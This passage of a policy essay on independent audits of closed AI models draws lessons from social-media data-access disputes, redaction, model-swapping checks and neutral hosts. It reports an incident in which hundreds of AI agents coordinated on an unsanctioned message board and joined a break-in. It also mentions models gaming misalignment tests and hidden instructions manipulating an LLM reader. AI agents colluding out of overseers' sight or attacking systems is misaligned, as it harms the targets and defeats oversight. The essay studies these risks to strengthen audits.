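An auditor could build a standard test from such tools. She would run the same 1,000 scenarios on every new model, ask the same question about its activations ("Does the model think this is a test?") and release the percentage of "yes" answers. The developer could approve the procedure once, and software could then approve each result for release. She might also need less of the developer's data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators using their tool can expose a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The human teams in Marks's game had relied heavily on that kind of data.

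A fluent description can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods. A standard test should require independent checks too. The developer must also train a new translator for each model. Both halves of the translator start as copies of that model, so it needs the same protection as the model's weights.

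Rules for audits would become outdated if they named a particular tool. A regulator who had required sparse feature dictionaries, for example, would have chosen a method that gave Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator little benefit overall. It would be safer to require that auditors be able to record activations, run their own programs on them, and update the tests.

Readable results also create more work for reviewers. If an auditor asked to release 10,000 descriptions of 50 words each, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need more than 33 hours to read them. The auditor could instead read the descriptions inside the environment and request the release of only the 20 that support her finding, along with a count of those that contradict it.

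## When the party holding the model is the party being audited

A statistical office loses nothing if an economist finds that schooling adds less to income than people thought. An AI developer could lose customers and investors over one unfavorable audit, yet in most designs for remote audits the developer approves the auditor's questions, runs her code and checks her results. The stakes are rising for Anthropic, which has filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before it sells shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

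This conflict of interest matters even when the developer is honest, because its staff will probably look harder for mistakes in a finding that embarrasses them than in one that flatters them. Social media companies had the same conflict when academics asked to study them, and their record shows where it can affect the results.

### Who chooses the questions

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, invited 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. The company did not pay them, and the lead academics had final say over the papers' content. The team registered its hypotheses before the analysis, so nobody could quietly drop a test with an unfavorable result. But only Meta's staff could work with the raw user data, so the project resembled remote execution.

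Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the project's independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model for others. He objected that Meta had set the agenda and that the academics' independence depended on the company's consent. The academics also relied on Meta's staff to learn what data existed, so they couldn't ask for tables they didn't know about.

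The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also began with an agreed list of seven questions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the questions included which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already published. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered.

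The seventh question was reasonable but the most likely to shift attention from the models to the test. The list left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers could therefore tell the public that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI published its own report, which the researchers did not see beforehand or try to verify.

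Three researchers had six days at OpenAI and could not examine everything. The weakness is that the company they were investigating helped decide what they left out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. They would let auditors change the scope as problems emerge and choose their own measures. Several of them work for organisations that carry out audits, so they may have an interest in giving auditors more control, but the Hugging Face terms support their point.

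### Data that turn out to be incomplete

In 2018 the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook's data. Its main dataset, released in February 2020, described how people had viewed and shared about 38 million web links. Researchers understood the dataset to cover all of Facebook's American users.

The dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users because Facebook had included only those whose political leaning it could estimate from their activity. Anyone who used it to study the whole country was therefore studying the more politically engaged users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem in 2021, when he found that the dataset's figures did not match those in a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed posts. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

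Nobody has shown that the omission was deliberate. But researchers had worked with the data for a year and a half, and nothing in the files showed that half the country was missing. Facebook had also added noise to protect users' privacy, which may have made small discrepancies look normal.

The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out this limit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. To test the fuller set, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95%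 of the messages.

Giglietto and METR could both check for gaps because they had a second record to compare with the first. A remote audit should also give the auditor a second record, preferably one that the company keeps for another purpose. If a developer billed its customers for 10 billion tokens in a week and its conversation logs contain only 6 billion, the auditor knows to ask about the rest. Beers and Toner list protection against deleted logs as one feature that future versions of OpenMined's system could include.

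### A system that changes during the study

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) is one of the election papers. It compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Some users got the newest-first feed for three months from late September 2020. They saw more material from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

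However, Facebook altered its usual feed during those months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that emergency changes around the election had cut the share of misinformation in people's feeds by at least 24%. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed partly with a temporary version of the usual feed that contained less misinformation. Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. Their comparison is still valid for the feed as it was at the time, but it is weaker evidence about the feed people use in a normal year.

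Facebook had good reasons for emergency measures during a tense election, and there is no evidence that it meant to influence the study. Still, a company that knows when a test will run and what it will measure could influence the result. An AI developer could postpone a risky update until the auditor had finished, or train its model on questions like the auditor's. Cotra writes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the tests for misalignment.

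Remote execution can make this worse if the developer reads the auditor's program before running it. An auditor can keep her questions encrypted, as AVERI did when it tested Gemini, but she can't easily hide the date of the audit or its general subject. She could ask for a window of several months and run the test on a day of her choice.

### Refusals and delays

A company can also refuse access on grounds that outsiders find hard to dispute. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political adverts. For the study, volunteers had installed a browser tool that recorded the adverts they saw. Facebook said the tool collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its obligations under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission then wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent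 it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

In that case the regulator had written the order, so it could contradict the company. Outsiders can seldom turn to such an authority. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model. Locking the model away may have been a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it also prevented an experiment that might have shown how readily the model would misbehave again.

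OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

A company can delay access to its data without ever refusing it. Facebook took almost two years to deliver Social Science One's main dataset, partly because of disputes over privacy. The first election papers appeared in July 2023, although the company had hoped for results as early as mid-2021. Social scientists can often tolerate such delays, but AI auditors can't. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

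### What redaction removes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a public version and a fuller private one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the private version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

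Another part of the same report shows how a true statement can mislead. According to the public version, AI had sped up Anthropic's research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but included a true figure above two as a plausible possibility. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

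METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The table compares the terms of three pieces of METR's work in 2026.

| Work | What METR could examine | The company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
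| Hugging Face investigation, August | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Some figures, and many direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's private risk report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

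The company with a veto removed nothing, and the heaviest redaction happened under milder terms. One likely reason is that the October reviewers saw only the risk report, while the November team saw far more of Anthropic's private data. An audit's terms are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn, and readers need to know what the company removed and whether it mattered.

Each of these METR reports opens with a statement about redaction. In the November assessment, METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on evidence it couldn't publish, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admits that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

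No such statement can record what an auditor decides not to write, and an auditor who needs the next invitation may soften a sentence before the company asks for changes. METR acknowledges that, during the Hugging Face investigation, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

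### Why some secrets should stay secret

Developers have secrets worth protecting, and many of their critics accept this. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits, write that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. For example, a full description of a safeguard could help someone bypass it. METR's private version of the Hugging Face report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. A competitor could use large amounts of a model's raw reasoning to train its own model, and readers lose little when a good paraphrase replaces a quotation.

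Anthropic's reason for its November redactions was that the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason is commercial, but people who fear a race to build powerful AI also have cause to take it seriously, because if a report explained exactly how Anthropic had sped up its research, its rivals might do the same.

This reason can cover almost everything in an audit of research speed, because the best evidence of danger is also the most useful information for competitors. Redaction can remove a secret like the width of a layer and leave the finding intact, but not when the finding is itself the secret, such as that a particular method doubled the pace of research. In that case, someone other than the public has to see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

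Companies also need a chance to correct mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and found that the agents made errors. It revised its draft after OpenAI commented on it. But OpenAI's comments also covered emphasis and tone, where it is harder to tell a correction from a request for more favorable wording.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

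In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the Chatbot Arena ranking. Meta had entered a version adjusted for conversation, which it labelled experimental. The version that people could download was different and later came 32nd. In an audit, where more is at stake, the party holding the model could likewise supply a different version from the one people use.

Attestation can show an auditor which program and weights ran in the enclave, but not which weights the developer uses to serve customers on other machines. A developer could submit one model for the audit and sell a less cautious one. Beers and Toner say that future systems could include checks against replacing an audited model with an unaudited one.

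The most direct check would be for the developer to serve its customers from enclaves as well. Each enclave would publish a fingerprint of its weights, which anyone could compare with the fingerprint from the audit. But a mismatch would not prove that the developer had cheated, because developers sometimes round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely even if the answers hardly change. Even when the weights match, hidden instructions or filters can make the model behave differently, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too.

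An auditor can also compare answers. She sends the same questions to the audited copy and to the public service, using settings that should make a model repeat its answer exactly. If the two systems differ on a share d of all questions, the chance that n random questions reveal no difference is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If the two models differ on 1% of questions, 300 questions give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one difference. If they differ on one question in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 questions for the same chance. She would also have to allow for small differences between computer chips, which can change an answer even when the weights are the same.

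She should send these questions from an ordinary customer's account, because a developer that recognised her could route them to the audited version. The second set of answers matters because reported outputs alone were useless for detecting the swapped responses that Goyal and colleagues simulated.

This comparison is impossible for a model that the developer uses only internally, because the auditor has no public service to query. She would need the company's deployment records, or a colleague inside the company who could inspect them. Even then, a determined developer might deceive her. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

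### Refusal logs, appeals and separate checkers

A developer could publish a log of the requests it refuses, much as the American statistical portal publishes the reasons for rejecting a project. Each entry might give the date, the kind of access the auditor wanted, the reason for refusal and how long the decision took. A request that received no answer within a fixed period should count as a refusal, because otherwise the developer could keep refusals out of the log by never replying.

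The public would still learn little from a count of refusals, because a developer that granted 95 out of 100 requests might have refused the five that mattered. The auditor could therefore mark the requests she considered essential and state whether her conclusions depended on them, as METR does for redactions. She might also avoid requests she expects the developer to refuse, so she should list what she would have examined if she had no restrictions.

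Some entries would have to be vague, since the full request might reveal a secret test or a feature of the model. The developer and the auditor could each store the full text and publish only its fingerprint. If a dispute arose later, neither could alter the text undetected.

A log can embarrass a developer but can't overturn its decision to withhold a result, so the auditor needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the company who can see the confidential information. The developer should have to state what the result would reveal and explain how. The person hearing the appeal could then look for something less drastic than refusal, such as releasing a rounded figure or a paraphrase. Appeals also need a deadline, because a ruling that takes months is of little use.

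METR has already done something similar without the power to overrule the company. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and assessed whether the redactions were justified. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and OpenAI negotiated how to describe each redaction, and if they could not agree on an important one, METR could warn readers about it.

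Developers could also separate the people who check outputs from those who sell the model. A security specialist would decide whether a table could expose the weights, and executives and press officers would not see the table before its release. The specialist would need to know how the auditor produced the table, but not what the auditor concluded from it.

This would help against casual interference, but the specialist would still work for the company and might own its shares. The auditor could look for bias by comparing how often the specialist blocks favourable and unfavourable results. Suppose an audit produces 40 of each, and the specialist blocks 4 favourable results and 16 unfavourable ones. The gap would not prove bias, because unfavourable results may contain more dangerous detail, such as a way round a safeguard, but it would be a good reason for somebody outside the company to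 read all 20 blocked results.

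## Neutral organisations as hosts and approvers

An outside organisation could do any or all of three jobs in the audit of a closed model: hold the weights, decide who may study them, and check results before they are released. LIS does all three for income data from many countries. In OpenSAFELY, two companies hold the patient records, NHS England approves the studies, and trained checkers review the results.

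Each job needs different strengths. A host needs good security and expensive chips, while an approver needs independence and preferably some legal power over the developer. A checker needs to know how results can leak information about a model.

### A university archive and Meta's posts

The Meta Content Library is a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms. Meta at first left the vetting of researchers to the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan, which reviewed every application independently. ICPSR's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) also ran a secure remote workspace where researchers could analyse posts with their own code. SOMAR's staff check results before the results leave the workspace, and its *FAQ* tells researchers to submit them at least ten business days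 before a deadline.

The arrangement was based on a contract, and Meta also gave the archive $1.3 million, according to the Institute for Social Research's *Democratizing social media data for research impact*. That was a small sum for ICPSR, which had a total budget of about $30 million and 824 members, according to its *Council Minutes* (2025). Its staff carried out 439 disclosure reviews across all its collections between July and March.

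ICPSR lost the job of vetting applications even though it did not depend on Meta's money. Applications moved to Meta's own portal on 8 December 2025 (SOMAR, 2026), and CASD, a French data centre, now reviews them. Marquier's *Le CASD* (2025) describes CASD as a non-profit body whose six members include France's statistical office and central bank. CASD's *New project with Meta* says the aim was to process applications faster while keeping the assessment independent. Meta's *Get access* says CASD's review takes two to three weeks, and Meta's own processing then takes about as long.

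Researchers can now choose between SOMAR's workspace and one that Meta runs. Meta's is free, while SOMAR has charged new users a $1,000 setup fee and $371 a month since March 2026, or $5,452 for a full first year. Researchers without grants will probably use Meta's, and so work on the machines of the company they are studying.

An undated contract clause published by ICPSR requires it, if the arrangement ends, to give Meta all the data Meta needs to take over the service and to help with the move for up to 120 days. This protects users from a sudden interruption. But an AI developer with the same right could replace its host halfway through an awkward audit, so the host would need a contract that let it finish any audit it had started.

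Some researchers object to the workspaces themselves. *Threads*, an assessment by the Brazilian research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, finds that the library does not meet a minimal standard because researchers cannot download structured data to their own computers. An AI developer would almost certainly insist on the same restriction.

### National coordinators and Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers get access to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the applications. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision, so most cases go to Ireland's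 Coimisiún na Meán.

If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, for example because the data would expose trade secrets. If it asks for one, it must propose another way to give access, and the coordinator decides. An AI developer under such a rule could still argue that a result would reveal its architecture, but someone other than the developer would judge the argument.

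The largest platforms also pay an annual supervisory fee to the European Commission, which enforces the system (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They therefore help pay for supervision without choosing the supervisor, unlike Meta with its archive.

So far, researchers have received no data through the system. The EU adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that the coordinators had approved none of them, according to a summary of her talk in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (2026).

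DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a refused request for TikTok data from the applicants' side. They waited about 80 working days, the period the rules allow, and failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, they had not proved their independence from commercial interests or justified the data and dates they asked for. Applicants have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. An AI auditor who had to name a developer's internal records in advance would face the same problem.

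Platforms themselves handle applications for public data under Article 40(12). The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok give inadequate access, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

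A neutral approver removes the conflict of interest but not necessarily the delay. Eighty working days is almost four months, and a developer may have replaced the model by then. An approver for AI audits would need a shorter deadline and enough specialist staff to meet it.

### MLCommons and its secret prompts

A neutral organisation can also hold the auditor's secrets. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, keeps about half of the benchmark's more than 24,000 test prompts secret from developers. The members that fund MLCommons include companies whose models it tests, which is a conflict of interest. But the members are also rivals, and none would want a competitor to see the prompts early.

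No law backs the arrangement. Keeping the prompts in secret storage protects them only until MLCommons sends them to a developer's servers for a test. The Gemini pilot avoided this exposure by using a secure enclave.

### A public service for studying open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already offers much of what an auditor of model internals would want, but for open models. Northeastern University leads it, with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. It has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, a model too large for most university groups to run, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

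A researcher uses NNsight, a free Python library, to mark the points in the model where she wants to read or change activations. The library converts her instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and returns the values she asked to save. Several researchers can share one copy of the model, because each person's changes affect only her own run.

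NDIF shows that researchers can do interpretability work on a model in somebody else's data centre. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so without learning the weights, because NDIF has no weights to hide. A host for a secret model would have to change several things:

- **Results.** NDIF can return the activations from both sides of a layer. The host of a secret model could not, because they reveal the layer's weights.
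- **Verification.** A researcher who doubts an NDIF result can download the same model and repeat the experiment. An auditor of a secret model would have to rely on attestation or on another auditor.
- **Sharing.** If a fault showed one NDIF user another's activations, the harm would usually be small. In an audit it could expose secret test questions, so each auditor might need a separate copy of the model, which would raise the cost.
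- **Users.** NDIF can admit people with little vetting, but a developer would want background checks and contracts.

### Who could do this for a frontier model

The table compares four candidates. The last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main weakness | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Can have legal authority and public funding | The state may want the model for itself | Deciding who gets access |
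| Nonprofit | Can specialise in audits | Depends on donors or on developers' consent | Checking results |
| Cloud provider | Already runs large models securely | May be an investor in the developer, or its competitor | Holding the weights |
| Enclave that neither side controls | Hides each side's secrets from the other | Cannot decide whether a question is worth asking | Holding the weights and enforcing fixed limits |

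Every additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to attack. Developers already keep copies in several data centres to serve their customers, and Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A rented enclave in one of those data centres would add less risk than a permanent copy at a nonprofit. The developer could load the weights for a single audit, and no usable copy would remain afterwards. A nonprofit could still approve the auditor and check the results without holding the model.

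Pour Demain's test ran GLM-5.1 on eight chips. At an illustrative rental price of $4 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost about $280,000 for a year of continuous use and $6,400 for a 200-hour audit. Larger models would cost more, but a developer could afford even ten times these amounts. Skilled people would probably cost more than the chips.

A host that depends on developers' gifts may hesitate to offend them. ICPSR's experience suggests that varied funding isn't enough, since Meta could move the vetting elsewhere regardless of ICPSR's finances. A law that imposed a compulsory fee, like the one in the DSA, and named the approver would deal with both problems. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.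 They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

A government institute with a copy of a model's weights might pass them to the army or the intelligence services. A private host offers only limited protection, because it must obey the law of its country. ICPSR, for example, was taking legal advice on American restrictions on sharing bulk data with users in six countries, including China and Russia. It had also lost grants from three federal agencies. A neutral host in the developer's own country may add little danger, because that government can already put pressure on the developer directly. A host abroad could add more. As a precaution, a government institute could approve audits but need the developer's key to unlock the model. The law would then have to penalise developers that withheld the key to block an audit.

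### A language model as the confidential reader

Some evidence may be too sensitive for any outsider to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse such material for the auditors. The developer and the auditor could choose an open language model that both can inspect, run it in a secure enclave and use it to process material that neither would show the other.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer trains its model on the model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide its intentions there. The auditor and developer write and sign a plan that lists the files the reader will receive, the question it will answer and the form of the answer. The developer sends the files to the enclave. Ordinary code, separate from the reader, then releases a single "yes" or "no", so each run reveals only one bit of information even if the reader malfunctions.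 A prototype already runs such plans in an enclave.

The reader will sometimes be wrong. A developer that received a false "yes" could submit further evidence inside the enclave and ask for another answer. It might abuse this right by changing the evidence until the reader said "no", so a public log would record every appeal and its outcome.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Because the reader is an open model, a dishonest developer could practise on its own copy until it found a hidden instruction that reliably produced a "no". A secret model would be harder to practise on, but then at least one side would have to trust a model it couldn't inspect. A possible compromise is to use five readers from suppliers in different countries and release only the majority's answer, so that a dishonest developer would have to manipulate at least three of them.

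The reader also can't detect files that nobody gave it. An embedded assessor could locate the training records and connect them to the enclave. The enclave could then answer the same question every week, and the assessor would return occasionally to check that the developer hadn't started keeping the relevant records elsewhere. This would reserve the assessor's time for the work that needs a person on site.

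### What the law can compel

Several rules already require outside scrutiny of AI developers, but no provision in the table expressly gives an independent auditor the right to examine activations or weights.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | How far it reaches into the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must have qualified outside evaluators test their models | "Appropriate" access, which the code does not define |
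| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The audit is of compliance with the law's own requirements |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines must have independent audits and give vetted researchers data | The act does not define "data" |

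The voluntary Code of Practice says appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a company could comply for a minor update by letting evaluators send prompts and read the answers. White-box access would suit a model with a large jump in abilities, or one whose release depended on the evaluation.

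Article 92 of the AI Act comes closest to a right of access to a model's internals. The phrase "other technical means" could plausibly cover a tool for recording activations, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access. But the power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so an independent auditor can't invoke it.

SB 315 has the clearest duty to hire an auditor. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the law also requires developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could check much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff. She might ask for model internals to test whether a safeguard works as the framework describes, but the duty does not by itself guarantee that she would get them.

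In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. The resulting duties, including those to researchers under Article 40, take effect in December 2026, four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI. A researcher studying a systemic risk might apply for records of how ChatGPT answers questions about elections. Whether she could also request activations depends on what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as anonymised and aggregated datasets that they have defined in advance. OpenAI could also object that activations would expose trade secrets, and the Digital Services Coordinator would then have to decide whether a safer form of access, such as remote execution, would address the objection.
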